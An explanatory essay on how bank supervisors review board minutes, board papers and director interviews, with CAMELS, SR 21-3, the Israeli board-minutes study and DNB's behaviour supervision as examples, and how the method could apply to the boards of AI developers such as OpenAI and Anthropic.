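# Supervisory review of board minutes and director meetings, applied to AI company boards

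## What is bank supervision, and what does a board of directors do?

Bank supervision is the continuing oversight of banks by public officials who can demand unpublished information from a bank and use their own judgement about what to do with it. In the United States, several agencies supervise banks, including the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and the Bank of England supervises banks in the United Kingdom through its Prudential Regulation Authority. Americans usually call these officials examiners.

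Part of a supervisor's job is to judge the people who lead the bank. To do this, supervisors read the papers sent to directors and the minutes of their meetings. Sometimes they also sit in on a meeting or talk to directors individually.

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also have boards of directors, and at least one of those boards can stop a product's release on safety grounds. Outsiders have little way of knowing how well it uses that power. Bank supervisors have long worked on much the same problem.

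### Access and discretion

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, defines supervision as access to non-public information combined with discretion to act on it, and proposes extending the method to AI companies. Access means that officials can review internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at any level, observe meetings and ask for more data, all without opening an investigation. Discretion means that they choose how to respond. They might offer informal advice, require a change in how the firm works, delay a new product, or escalate to formal penalties.

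The OCC's *Director's Book* (2020), a guide for bank directors, describes how the agency supervises American national banks and federal savings associations. Each bank gets a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months, and the OCC may choose to examine it more often. Every large bank (generally one with over $50 billion in assets) has an examiner-in-charge assigned to it full time, and the largest and most complex banks have teams of examiners. The OCC's supervision also covers a bank's subsidiaries and affiliates, and work that outside contractors do for the bank. When examiners find serious problems, the OCC can order the bank to stop a practice, fine the bank, or remove individual officers and directors.

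To see how supervision differs from other kinds of oversight, suppose a bank doubles its lending to property developers in a year and stays within every legal limit. Under rules alone, it has done nothing wrong. An external auditor, whom the bank hires and pays, gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair, and the accounts pass if the loans are sound at year end. A civil or criminal investigator normally needs to suspect an offence before starting, and the work ends with a charge, a settlement or a closed file. A supervisor can ask in the third month, without suspecting an offence, why the bank is growing so fast, who approved it and what the directors heard about the risk. If the answers are poor, she can press the bank to slow down. She will return next quarter either way, because supervision has no end date.

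Wills lists several drawbacks of this freedom. Officials with wide discretion can act arbitrarily, and a firm may not be able to tell in advance what will satisfy them. They can also grow too deferential to the industry they oversee, especially where it pays far better than the government does. An agency that holds many firms' secrets becomes a target for hackers. Much of the current American argument over how supervisors should rate a bank's leadership stems from complaints that supervisors are arbitrary and unpredictable.

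### What a board does

A board of directors is a small group that holds final authority over a company and delegates the running of it to a chief executive. *Corporate and Risk Governance* (2019), the OCC's manual for examiners, firmly separates the board, which sets direction and oversees, from management, which runs the bank from day to day. The directors choose the chief executive, oversee that person's work and pay, and must be willing to replace them if the work is bad. They also set the bank's strategy and its risk appetite, meaning how much risk of each kind it is prepared to take, and hold managers to the resulting limits.

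A full board meets too rarely to do all this in detail, so it divides the work among committees of directors. Most large companies have separate committees for audit, pay and nominating new directors, and large banks also have a risk committee. The committees send reports or minutes to the full board. Where one person is both chief executive and chair, the OCC expects the board to appoint a lead director who is independent of management. The lead director helps set the agenda and runs the sessions that executives do not attend.

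Board meetings can be inspected later because they follow a routine that produces documents. Before the meeting, staff send the directors a board pack containing proposals that need a decision, reports from the business, financial figures and risk reports. The directors meet, ask questions and vote. Someone, typically the company secretary, then drafts the minutes, which become the official record once the directors have corrected and approved them. The OCC wants the minutes to be approved at the next meeting and to show who attended and how each director voted. It also counts the board pack as part of the record.

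Some directors are executives of the company, but independent directors matter most to a supervisor. The OCC defines an outside director as a board member whom the bank does not employ. An independent director must also have no family ties, and no material business or professional ties, to the bank or its managers, but may own shares. A partner in the bank's main law firm would therefore be an outside director but not an independent one. Supervisors expect directors, especially independent ones, to provide "credible challenge", which means questioning that tests management's proposals and can change them.

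An independent director, however, has no other connection to the company, so she knows little about it except what it tells her. She may spend a few days a month on the role, while the chief executive works there every day and has thousands of staff. Managers write most of the board pack and decide how much space each problem gets. Even when they act in good faith, the director may not learn enough to ask the right questions. For example, a risk team may write a ten-page memo about its concerns, which its department head cuts to two pages. The board pack may then have room for only one amber square on a chart, and the director who reads the chart won't know that there is a memo to ask about.

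The OCC's remedies all try to give directors sources of information beyond what management chooses to show them. Directors should be able to speak to any employee if they need to, partly so that information reaching the board is "not overly filtered". They should have money to hire their own experts, and new directors should get training in the bank's business and its risks. These things help, but a director still has to know whom to call and what to ask. A board can therefore look passive either because its directors did not press management or because nobody gave them the information they needed to do so. A supervisor with access to both management's files and the board's can compare the two, which an independent director usually cannot do.

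### Why supervisors rate the board

Banks borrow most of the money they lend, much of it from depositors whom the state insures. Shareholders and executives collect the gains when a risky strategy works, but the deposit insurer or other banks can bear much of the loss when it fails. Supervisors therefore want someone inside the bank to restrain management, since they neither can nor want to run it themselves. They also hope for early warning, because losses tend to show up in the accounts after the decisions that caused them. Evidence that nobody questioned a decision may arrive while there is still time to act.

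In the United States, this judgement is part of a score called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 and give the bank an overall "composite" rating on the same scale. The ratings are confidential, but they affect, for example, what a bank pays for deposit insurance and how easily it can get permission to expand. The management component covers both the board and the executives. Under the OCC manual, it reflects how able and willing each group is, in its own role, to identify, measure, monitor and control the bank's risks.

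For three decades, the management component has counted for more than the others. The 1996 framework tells examiners to give management "special consideration" when they set the composite rating. In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the American banking agencies agree on common standards, proposed deleting that phrase. Bankers had complained about management's influence on the composite, and the FFIEC's notice in the Federal Register (2026) reported an analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 in which management appeared to be the most influential component, particularly in recent years.

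The council also proposed narrowing the judgement itself. Examiners would generally rate management 3 or worse only if weak risk management had produced material financial risk, with exceptions for matters such as unreliable reporting or significant breaches of law. Weaknesses that had caused neither material financial risk nor a visible decline in the bank's condition could not by themselves support a composite rating of 4 or 5. The proposal would also remove several items from the list of things to assess, including management succession and the bank's responsiveness to its auditors and supervisors.

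The heads of the agencies did not fully agree even on this draft. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026), the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, welcomed the shift in focus from a bank's process for managing risk to what materially affects its finances. The Comptroller of the Currency, Jonathan Gould, wanted to go further. He objected that the management rating double-counts, because a bank with bad loans is marked down once for asset quality and again for having had the managers who made the loans. *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (Rossi, 2026), an opinion piece in the trade newspaper American Banker, argued instead that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future trouble.

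The agencies' own statistic is consistent with both views. The management rating could dominate the composite because examiners rely too heavily on soft impressions, or because those impressions pick up something that the financial components miss. We could tell which by testing whether a poor management rating predicts trouble at banks whose other ratings are still good. The underlying disagreement is about whether a weak board should count against a company before anything has gone wrong. That question is harder to avoid in AI, where smaller losses may not come first as a warning of the worst outcomes.

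On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced the final version of its CAMELS revision, which keeps the system's basic structure and focuses the ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. The council can only recommend the revision, so each agency has to adopt it itself. The OCC's examiners will keep using the existing system until the OCC adopts the revision (Newsroom America, *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System*, 2026).

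Supervisors in the euro area assess the board more separately, under internal governance and risk management. This is one of four elements in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, which the European Central Bank carries out each year for the banks it supervises directly. The other three are the business model, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity and funding. The supervisor scores each element and combines the results into an overall score, which helps determine how much extra capital the bank must hold.

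### The boards of the AI companies

In November 2023, a nonprofit board of six people controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Three of them worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were not employees. The board removed Altman that month, but he returned within days.

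OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation controls the business, and on its *Our structure* page that the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, says that only the Foundation can appoint the directors, but that it is not the only party with the right to dismiss them.

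The *Our structure* page lists Altman and seven independent directors of the Foundation: Bret Taylor, who chairs it, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. The list predates some appointments. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported in July that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were joining OpenAI's boards. Two of the directors therefore run banks and presumably have experience of being supervised. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If nobody has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors.

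The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and Christiano has joined, is responsible for safety. Its main power comes from terms that Delaware's Attorney General secured in October 2025. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the committee can require mitigations, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Group's directors are barred from considering stockholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security.

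On paper, the committee has the final say, and few bank committees have a comparable veto over a single product. Whether it works as a check is disputed. Transformer noted that the boards of the Foundation and the Group were nearly identical and described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval. Christiano is more hopeful about his new colleagues. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he found it encouraging that the committee, the rest of the board and the leadership took seriously the risk of losing control of AI, though he also wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI does not publish its minutes, so outsiders cannot verify whether directors defer in meetings.

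Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. It has an ordinary board and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. It also said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust therefore influences who sits on the board, while the board oversees management.

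Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google, have the conventional boards of listed companies, with audit committees of independent directors. They must publish their directors' names and committee memberships and how often the board met, but they need not publish minutes. Their founders hold shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, both Alphabet directors, together have about half of its votes. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive and controls a majority of its votes, so he can vote out the directors who oversee him.

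## What can a supervisor learn from minutes and board packs?

Banks do not normally publish their minutes either, but a supervisor can ask for them. An examiner reads them alongside the board packs, which show what management told the directors. The minutes show what the directors did about it, to the extent that anyone wrote it down.

The Federal Reserve's *Duties and Responsibilities of Directors* (1995) sets out this work for examiners of state member banks (state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System). Parts of its procedure date from 1984. The OCC manual repeats several of the same steps almost word for word, so the basic method has changed little in decades. The OCC also has its examiners check the minutes for evidence that directors credibly challenged management's decisions, a step the older procedure leaves out.

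### The review, step by step

The examiner first obtains the minutes of every board meeting since the last examination and the complete set of reports the directors received for their latest meeting. The OCC's longer list of documents includes committee minutes and charters, the board's assessments of its own performance, internal risk assessments, and reports from executives and front-line units. Examiners choose from the list to suit the bank, and the OCC expects they will seldom need every step.

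She then reads and summarises the minutes, meeting by meeting. She notes formal matters, such as whether the board broke its own bylaws and whether the full board ratified what its committees did. She also notes how the board works. The OCC wants to know whether one director or group dominated the discussion, what the directors said about entering a new line of business, and what they did after reading reports from auditors and examiners. Under the Federal Reserve's procedure, committee minutes go to the examiner covering that part of the bank, so the examiner who reads the loan committee's minutes also reviews the loans. The examiner also lists any major area that no committee oversees.

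Examiners check the minutes against what they find elsewhere in the bank. If a colleague reviewing the loan book finds a large loan to a director's company that the minutes never mention, the OCC tells the examiner to find out why the board did not discuss the loan, how the bank approved it, and whether that director stayed out of the vote. An omission from the minutes can therefore be a finding, but examiners can only spot it if they know about the missing item from another source.

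The next step is to compare the board pack with the information management had. In the Federal Reserve's procedure, the examiner gives copies of the directors' reports to the colleagues who are examining lending, investments and other areas. They have seen the bank's own records, so they can judge whether the reports were accurate, timely and detailed enough for an intelligent decision. An OCC examiner can do a similar check by comparing the pack with the front-line reports. In the earlier example, where a ten-page memo was reduced to one amber square on a chart, an examiner would find the memo at this step.

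She also lists what the board never receives but needs. The Federal Reserve gives examiners a guide to what directors should see, which includes:

- monthly accounts compared with the previous month, the same month of an earlier year and the budget, with explanations of any large differences
- significant overdue loans and large new ones
- new lawsuits, and the progress of existing ones
- all letters to the board from the Federal Reserve
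- a thorough report on any major project that the directors must decide on.

Some gaps are visible only over time. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), which draws on a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies, describes a chief executive who regularly reported operational figures to the board. The figures kept getting worse, and eventually he stopped reporting them. An examiner with only the latest pack might not notice that they were missing, but with a year of packs she could see the month in which they disappeared. This is a reason to ask for more than the single sample pack that the Federal Reserve's procedure requires.

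Finally, the examiner follows a few decisions from start to finish. She might choose the bank's largest new business, a risk limit it exceeded and a serious audit finding. For each, she reads the paper that went to the directors, then the minutes of the discussion, then later minutes and the bank's own records to see whether anyone did what the board asked. The manuals divide this among several steps. The Federal Reserve has examiners establish who is responsible for correcting problems and how the board confirms that they have done so, while the OCC has them look for items the board meant to revisit.

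Tracing a decision this way can change who seems to have made it. One of the Israeli companies lost a major strategic partner and had to find another. The chief executive kept the board informed about his negotiations, chose the new partner himself, and told the directors afterwards. They voted only on the legal paperwork, two meetings later. The earlier minutes show that the directors had formally approved nothing before he made the choice, but someone who read only the resolution would conclude that the board had approved the partnership.

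The examiner ends by judging how effective the board is. The Federal Reserve includes the quality of the directors' reports in this judgement and asks examiners to identify any weakness in the flow of information from operating managers. This makes the judgement fairer, because if the directors approved a bad loan policy relying on a misleading paper, most of the blame should fall on whoever wrote or edited the paper.

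### The standards for a good board

The procedure sets out what the examiner should read, but she also needs some idea of what a good board does. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness*, issued in February 2021 as supervisory letter SR 21-3, describes this for the largest American financial firms. It covers American bank and savings-and-loan holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, and any non-bank financial company the government has designated as systemically important.

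The guidance describes five attributes of an effective board. Such a board:

1. sets a clear strategy and a risk appetite that fit together
2. directs management about the information it needs
3. holds senior management accountable
4. supports the independence and standing of the risk and internal audit functions
5. keeps its own membership and structure fit for the firm.

Under the second attribute, directors share responsibility for a poor board pack. An effective board judges the quality of the information it receives and tells management what to change. It also looks for information outside regular meetings, including from staff below the chief executive's direct reports. Bad papers are therefore not a full excuse for a director who received them for two years and never complained.

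The Federal Reserve expects directors to challenge management's assessments when they find a weakness or gap, when the information is incomplete, or when there is another good reason. It also expects the board to act if decision-makers ignore the views of risk or audit staff. It does not ask directors to object to a certain share of proposals, so an examiner applying this standard needs to know whether there was something to challenge. Approving a proposal without comment after the risk department objected to it is much worse than approving a routine lease without comment.

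According to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, the assessment of the board is one element of a firm's rating for governance and controls. That rating is part of a system for large financial institutions that is separate from CAMELS and also rates capital and liquidity. The Federal Reserve chose broad principles over uniform requirements because large firms differ so much. The drawback is that two examiners could read the same minutes and reasonably disagree about them.

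Outside the United States, many supervisors start from *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), issued by the Basel Committee. The committee, hosted by the BIS, is a group of bank supervisors from many countries that agrees on standards for each country to put into effect. The BIS's summary, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023), explains that national authorities should apply the thirteen principles as they see fit, since laws differ. Under the principles, a board should keep records of what it reviewed, recommended and decided, including dissenting opinions, and let the supervisor see them. A bank that follows the principles should therefore have some written record of any disagreement.

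### Signs of challenge

No manual gives a formula for finding challenge in a set of papers, but the procedures and standards together suggest what to look for.

| Part of the record | Suggests challenge | Suggests its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Specific questions, with management's answers | The board "noted" report after report |
| Papers | Directors send a paper back, or wait for better information | Late or overlong papers, and no complaint about them |
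| Proposals | Directors change an amount, a date or a condition | Directors approve everything as management drafted it |
| Votes | A dissent or abstention, with a reason | Unanimous approval of something the risk staff opposed |
| Actions | An owner, a deadline and a later entry that closes the matter | Tasks that slip from meeting to meeting, or vanish |

A recorded question is the weakest of these signs, as two of the Israeli companies show. Both boards had to decide on a costly early retirement plan for a large number of employees, and in both meetings directors asked about the costs. The first chief executive gave a total without explaining how he had calculated it, and his board approved the plan almost at once. The second gave detailed figures, but his board still asked how the company would choose who could retire early and which professions it would hire from to replace them. It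 approved the plan only at the next meeting, after discussing the answers. An examiner who only counted meetings in which someone asked about costs would rate the two boards the same.

Postponed decisions are better evidence, because delay is a setback for management. The OCC says directors should postpone a decision if management has not given them enough information to make it. If this keeps happening, the board should look at how it runs its meetings or how management responds to directors' questions. A long list of postponed decisions might therefore mean that the directors are careful and management is poor, in which case the examiner would rate the two differently.

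The most useful sign is probably a closed action, since anyone can ask a good question and then forget about it. If the directors asked for a loss estimate in March, received it in June and lowered a limit in July, the examiner can check each stage against documents that different people wrote at different times.

### One decision, two sets of minutes

The following example is invented. A bank has a limit of $2 billion on its lending to property developers. Management proposes to raise it to $3 billion, and the board's risk committee agrees to $2.3 billion. The company secretary could minute the decision like this:

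> The Committee considered a paper on the limit for lending to property developers. After discussion, the Committee approved a limit of $2.3 billion and asked management to report back in June.

Or like this:

> Management proposed a limit of $3 billion. Ms Adeyemi asked how many existing borrowers had missed a construction deadline. The Chief Risk Officer said about one in five, and accepted that the paper should have given the figure. Mr Lund asked what the bank would lose if property prices fell by a quarter. Management had not estimated this. The Committee approved a limit of $2.3 billion and asked for an estimate by its June meeting. Mr Lund voted against because he wanted no increase before seeing the estimate.

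The examiner can infer from the first version alone that the committee met, had a paper and made a decision. She cannot tell whether anybody challenged management, because "after discussion" could describe a long argument or brief, polite agreement.

The supervisor learns more from the board pack, which shows that management had asked for $3 billion. Somebody cut the increase by 70%. The directors may have done so, or management may have lowered its own request before the meeting because the finance department objected. The pack also has no figure for missed deadlines, so the paper was inadequate whether a director asked for the figure in the meeting or the committee decided without it.

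An examiner can answer most of these questions from the second version. It records who pressed management and on what, and shows that management's answers affected the outcome. The examiner can also check whether the June pack contained the loss estimate, whether lending stayed below $2.3 billion, and whether later papers reported missed deadlines. If the estimate never arrived and nobody asked about it again, the fuller minutes would count against the committee because they prove the directors knew about the gap.

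Both texts could accurately describe the same meeting, so an examiner who marks down the first board and praises the second may only be comparing how their secretaries write.

### Counting disagreements

An examiner with a full year of minutes can also count. Suppose the same invented bank has these totals for its board and risk committee:

| Over one year | Number |
|---|---|
| Decisions that management put to directors | 60 |
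| Approved as proposed | 57 |
| Approved with changes | 2 |
| Refused | 1 |
| Votes that were not unanimous | 1 |
| Requests for more information | 9 |
| Requests that management met on time | 5 |

The directors changed or refused three of 60 proposals, or 5%. It is hard to tell whether this is low without comparing other boards, and outsiders rarely see board minutes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study is valuable because it uses uncensored minutes from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake, nine of them wholly state-owned. The minutes run to 4,758 pages, cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009, and record what each person said.

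The researchers used the minutes to code each of the 2,459 items that the directors discussed. They recorded whether the item was a decision or only an update, whether the vote followed the chief executive's proposal, and whether it was unanimous. They also recorded whether the board asked for more information, whether it had more than one option, and whether it took an initiative, such as revising the terms of a lease or writing a new policy. Schwartz-Ziv did all the coding by hand and went through it at least twice. No second person coded the items independently, so readers have to trust her judgement on borderline cases.

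Open disagreement was rare. Boards fully rejected the chief executive's position in 0.9% of decisions and partly departed from it in another 1.5%, a combined 2.5% as reported in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013). (The working paper's abstract gives 3.3%, but elsewhere in that paper 3.3% is the average share of votes that were not unanimous.) The combined rate was 1% for business matters and 4.5% for personnel and benefits. In 99% of cases, directors had a single proposal to accept or reject.

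The boards were less passive than these votes suggest. On average, they asked for further information or an update on 8% of items and took an initiative on 8.1%. The rate of requests ranged from 1% at one company to 21% at another. In 63% of meetings, the directors made such a request, took an initiative or declined to vote with the chief executive. A supervisor who counted only votes would have missed most of this activity.

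The study's figures also help show how little one year's count can prove. Suppose a board disagrees with management on 2.5% of decisions, as the Israeli boards did, and each decision is independent. Over 60 decisions it would disagree 1.5 times on average. The chance of no disagreements is 0.975 to the power of 60, or about 22%, and the chance of three or more is about 19%. A board no more assertive than the Israeli ones could therefore easily have the invented bank's three disagreements, or none.

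A year without disagreement is still some evidence of passivity, because it is about four and a half times as likely from a board that never disagrees as from one that disagrees at the Israeli average rate. But that average may itself be too low, and a board that isn't passive can also go a year without disagreement. Management may avoid proposing what it knows the directors will refuse, or may revise a paper after a committee chair criticises a draft. Directors may also argue at length and then vote together. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that disagreement was common before the vote, and that directors in the minority often voted with the majority.

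They give an example in which counting votes would be misleading. Two boards each thought their chief executive's budget was much too high. One made its chief executive prepare a new budget with large cuts. The other backed down when its chief executive said he regarded the intervention as close to a vote of no confidence. The second board's vote counts as agreement, but the minutes describe a failed challenge, which may make that meeting the more important of the two for a supervisor.

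Nobody should treat 2.5% as a target for banks. Ministers appointed the Israeli directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting, and the researchers expect that better-paid directors would be more active. The chief executives could not sit on the boards, though they attended nearly every meeting. The minutes were also unusually detailed, at around 14 pages per board meeting. An examiner with two pages of resolutions could count the votes but would miss many of the questions and requests. I expect an examiner would learn most from the last two rows of the invented tally, which show that management failed to answer four of nine requests on time. She can then look up whether the directors did anything about it.

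### What reviews of board papers have found

Official inquiries have used board papers to examine banks after something went wrong. In August 2017, Australia's financial intelligence agency sued the Commonwealth Bank of Australia over breaches of money-laundering law. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, appointed a panel of three to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. The panel read board and committee papers and minutes, and interviewed directors and executives.

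*Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018) found that the board and its committees had not adequately overseen or challenged management on non-financial risks, such as breaking the law, mistreating customers or having systems fail. Years of financial success had made the bank complacent. The audit committee had not pressed executives hard enough to fix serious problems that internal auditors had found, including weak controls against money laundering. APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement.

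The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, then looked at seven large financial firms, including the Commonwealth Bank and the other three major banks. Its staff read board and risk committee documents and interviewed directors and executives. In *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk* (2019), ASIC reported that management had often operated outside the risk appetite the board had approved, especially for compliance, and that boards had tolerated this for long periods. It also found that long, dense board packs often obscured important information. ASIC thought boards should take more control over what management sent them.

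Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, published *The failure of HBOS plc* in 2015. HBOS was a large bank that had grown quickly, lending heavily on commercial property, and needed a rescue in 2008. The investigators used interviews and the bank's internal documents, including board papers and minutes. They concluded that the board had not sufficiently challenged the growth strategy and that its non-executive directors had too little banking experience.

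The findings about follow-up and information seem to me the most persuasive, because they depend least on the wording of the minutes. If a bank exceeds its own compliance limit for many months, the dates and figures are in the packs, and audit reports show whether auditors kept finding the same serious weakness. The conclusion that HBOS's directors did not challenge the strategy enough needs more interpretation, since they may have raised doubts that the minutes left out. Interviews can help fill that gap, though former directors of a failed bank have good reason to exaggerate the doubts they raised.

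Hindsight also limits what these reviews can show. The investigators knew that HBOS had failed and that the Commonwealth Bank was in serious trouble before they opened the files, and ASIC's work followed a public inquiry into misconduct across the industry. None of the reviews compared the papers with those of similar banks that had avoided trouble. The Israeli study suggests that boards may normally approve management's proposals almost unanimously, so finding this at a failed bank is weak evidence of why it failed. The reviews show that examiners can find serious weaknesses in board papers, but not how often an examiner reading the same papers two years earlier would have recognised them, or how many healthy banks she would have wrongly suspected.

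### Who writes the minutes

The main weakness of the method is that the people under review produce most of the evidence. Managers write the papers, and the secretary who drafts the minutes usually works for the company too. The directors who approve the draft benefit if it makes them look careful.

Boards and their secretaries know what examiners want to see because the OCC's manual is public. It says that minutes should have enough detail to reflect that directors knew the relevant facts, deliberated carefully and provided credible challenge when necessary, and it tells examiners to look for evidence of that challenge in the minutes. A secretary can satisfy this by adding "following robust challenge from directors" to each item. The more weight supervisors put on such phrases, the more often secretaries will add them, and the less reliable they will be as evidence that directors challenged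 anything.

A cautious lawyer, however, may advise the secretary to record decisions and leave out the discussion. The OCC warns that shareholders who sue a bank's directors may be able to obtain the minutes, and a question that impresses an examiner could help a plaintiff show that the directors knew about a danger. Sparse minutes might therefore reflect legal caution rather than a passive board, and a passive board might produce detailed minutes because it knows what examiners look for.

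Examiners can partly protect themselves by relying on evidence that would be hard to fabricate afterwards. Dated drafts show whether someone removed a warning before the paper reached the directors. The loan records show whether the bank kept to the lower limit. If the bank kept the secretary's first draft of the minutes, examiners can compare it with the approved version to see what changed. Fabricating all of this consistently would be much harder than adding a sentence to the minutes about robust challenge, and would take many more people.

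Even honest and complete documents leave out what happened outside the meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach believe that most of a board's work takes place in its meetings, but they acknowledge that important exchanges also happen elsewhere, and that their data miss these unless they were mentioned in the minutes. If an independent director phones the chief executive the night before a meeting and persuades him to withdraw a reckless proposal, the proposal will appear in neither the final pack nor the minutes. The examiner will read the record of an uneventful meeting, and will learn about the call only if she asks the director or the chief executive.

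## What do observing meetings and interviewing directors add?

An examiner who wants to learn about a phone call between two board meetings has to talk to the people who were on it. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has published one of the fullest accounts of how to do this. It supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, and in 2010 it began to examine how their boards behave. DNB had concluded from the financial crisis that directors could perform badly even in a firm with adequate governance structures.

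DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015), a handbook for other supervisors, describes a method that draws heavily on psychology. Examiners study how a group makes decisions, how its leader acts and how its members talk to each other. They also look for less visible causes, such as distrust between members. Each director's competence is tested separately.

Dutch financial firms have a management board of executives and a supervisory board of non-executives that oversees it. DNB has mostly examined management boards, so much of its evidence is about executives failing to challenge their own chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation's board, on which Altman is the only listed executive, is more like a supervisory board. DNB's evidence therefore applies only partly to independent directors.

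### How DNB examines a board

An examination has four stages. The examiners decide what to look at (which DNB calls context analysis), collect evidence (risk identification), judge it (risk assessment) and press the board to change (risk mitigation).

In the context analysis, the examiners read about the firm's business, committees, pay and staff surveys, and talk to the colleagues who supervise it day to day. Those colleagues have sometimes asked for the examination. In one case, a medium-sized firm had a long record of compliance problems, and neither a fine nor a stronger position for its risk managers had made much difference. Its supervisors felt they were missing something about how people behaved there.

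The examiners then choose a central question. At one large institution, for example, the regular supervisors could not tell whether the management board or the supervisory board was in charge. The examiners mapped the working relationships at the top and focused on the supervisory board because it seemed to link management with the two main shareholders.

Next the examiners choose one strategic decision to follow, such as a merger or a new product. DNB prefers strategic decisions to routine matters like credit policy, where calculation can settle more of the answer. Following a single decision also lets them ask everyone about the same events and compare the answers. But that decision may not be typical, because a board may take unusual care over a merger and approve smaller matters with little scrutiny.

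The first stage ends with a face-to-face meeting with the management board. The examiners explain what they are looking at and acknowledge that it is awkward to ask for openness from people who are required to take part.

Supervisors collect most of the evidence during risk identification. They begin with papers on the chosen decision, including minutes and any analysis of different scenarios. DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* (2013), a brochure for the industry, says that good minutes make clear what the board weighed in each decision. It lists both very sketchy minutes and literal accounts of the meeting as bad practice. The papers of a well-run Dutch firm should therefore explain its decisions, but they may not show who argued with whom.

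Directors also complete a written self-assessment on decision-making, leadership, communication and relations within the board. A few have referred DNB to their curriculum vitae or written that they did not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists on answers. Issues that come up in several directors' answers become topics for the interviews. Examiners may also survey employees, and they usually watch a board meeting towards the end.

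One of DNB's anonymised cases shows what this work can uncover. A small institution was making serious losses. Its investment strategy banned a class of shares that had previously lost it a lot of money, but the board approved a proposal that included them. The board had not involved the risk and compliance officers early enough, and the risk analysis left out several major risks. The chief executive pushed the decision through and obstructed further questions. The institution lost a substantial part of its capital.

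An examiner could have found the breach of strategy and the thin risk analysis in the files, but would probably have needed interviews to learn how the chief executive treated people who asked questions.

### Judging the evidence

In the risk assessment, each interviewer first sorts their own findings, so the team starts from several separate readings of the evidence. The team accepts a conclusion only if more than one tool supports it. Supervisors who took no part in the examination then question the team about what it saw and how it interpreted what it saw. Some come from DNB's regular supervision and others from the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets, the country's other financial supervisor. The team rates the risk red, orange or green, and then has to defend the rating to its peers again.

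DNB spends a lot of time on these peer challenge sessions because it accepts that supervisors' training and personal history affect how they interpret behaviour. A lawyer and a psychologist, for example, may disagree about what a long silence meant. Peer challenge should catch cases where an examiner draws too strong a conclusion from one remark. It is less likely to catch errors in the interview notes, since the challengers were not in the room, or assumptions that most supervisors share.

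To mitigate risks, the examiners first discuss their findings with the board. DNB relies less on written reports because it thinks directors are more likely to change if they recognise the problem themselves. At one institution, the examiners told top management that it was good at giving messages but bad at listening to the replies. The managers rejected this and complained, but a few weeks later they admitted the difficulty in front of a larger group of colleagues and asked for help. If persuasion fails, DNB can have executives replaced, though it regards this as an extreme step.

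A board is rated red, which calls for pressure and quick intervention, when it cannot question its own beliefs and does not recognise its risky behaviour. This is worrying because a board that correctly thinks the examiners are mistaken will also fail to recognise the behaviour. DNB also notes that firms often acknowledge its results and takes this as a sign that it has found the essential issues, although a firm has good reason to agree with its supervisor. If DNB counts agreement as confirmation and disagreement as a further problem, the board's reaction is not much of a test, so examiners need to test their findings with documents and outside challengers.

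### Interviewing directors

DNB treats interviews as the core of the method because they suit questions about motives and beliefs, let the interviewer see how someone reacts to a sensitive subject, and require the director to answer without help. Examiners talk to members of both boards and to staff, sometimes including people in risk, compliance and internal audit. They prepare questions but can follow up on what they hear, and they keep a verbatim record to compare answers and collect quotations.

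The interviewer asks the director what her formal role in the decision was and what she actually did. The interviewer also asks for particular incidents, because most directors will say that their board welcomes debate if the question is general. Recurring words are worth following up too. On one board, several members talked about "respect", so the examiners asked every member what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still getting to know each other and were too polite to criticise each other plainly.

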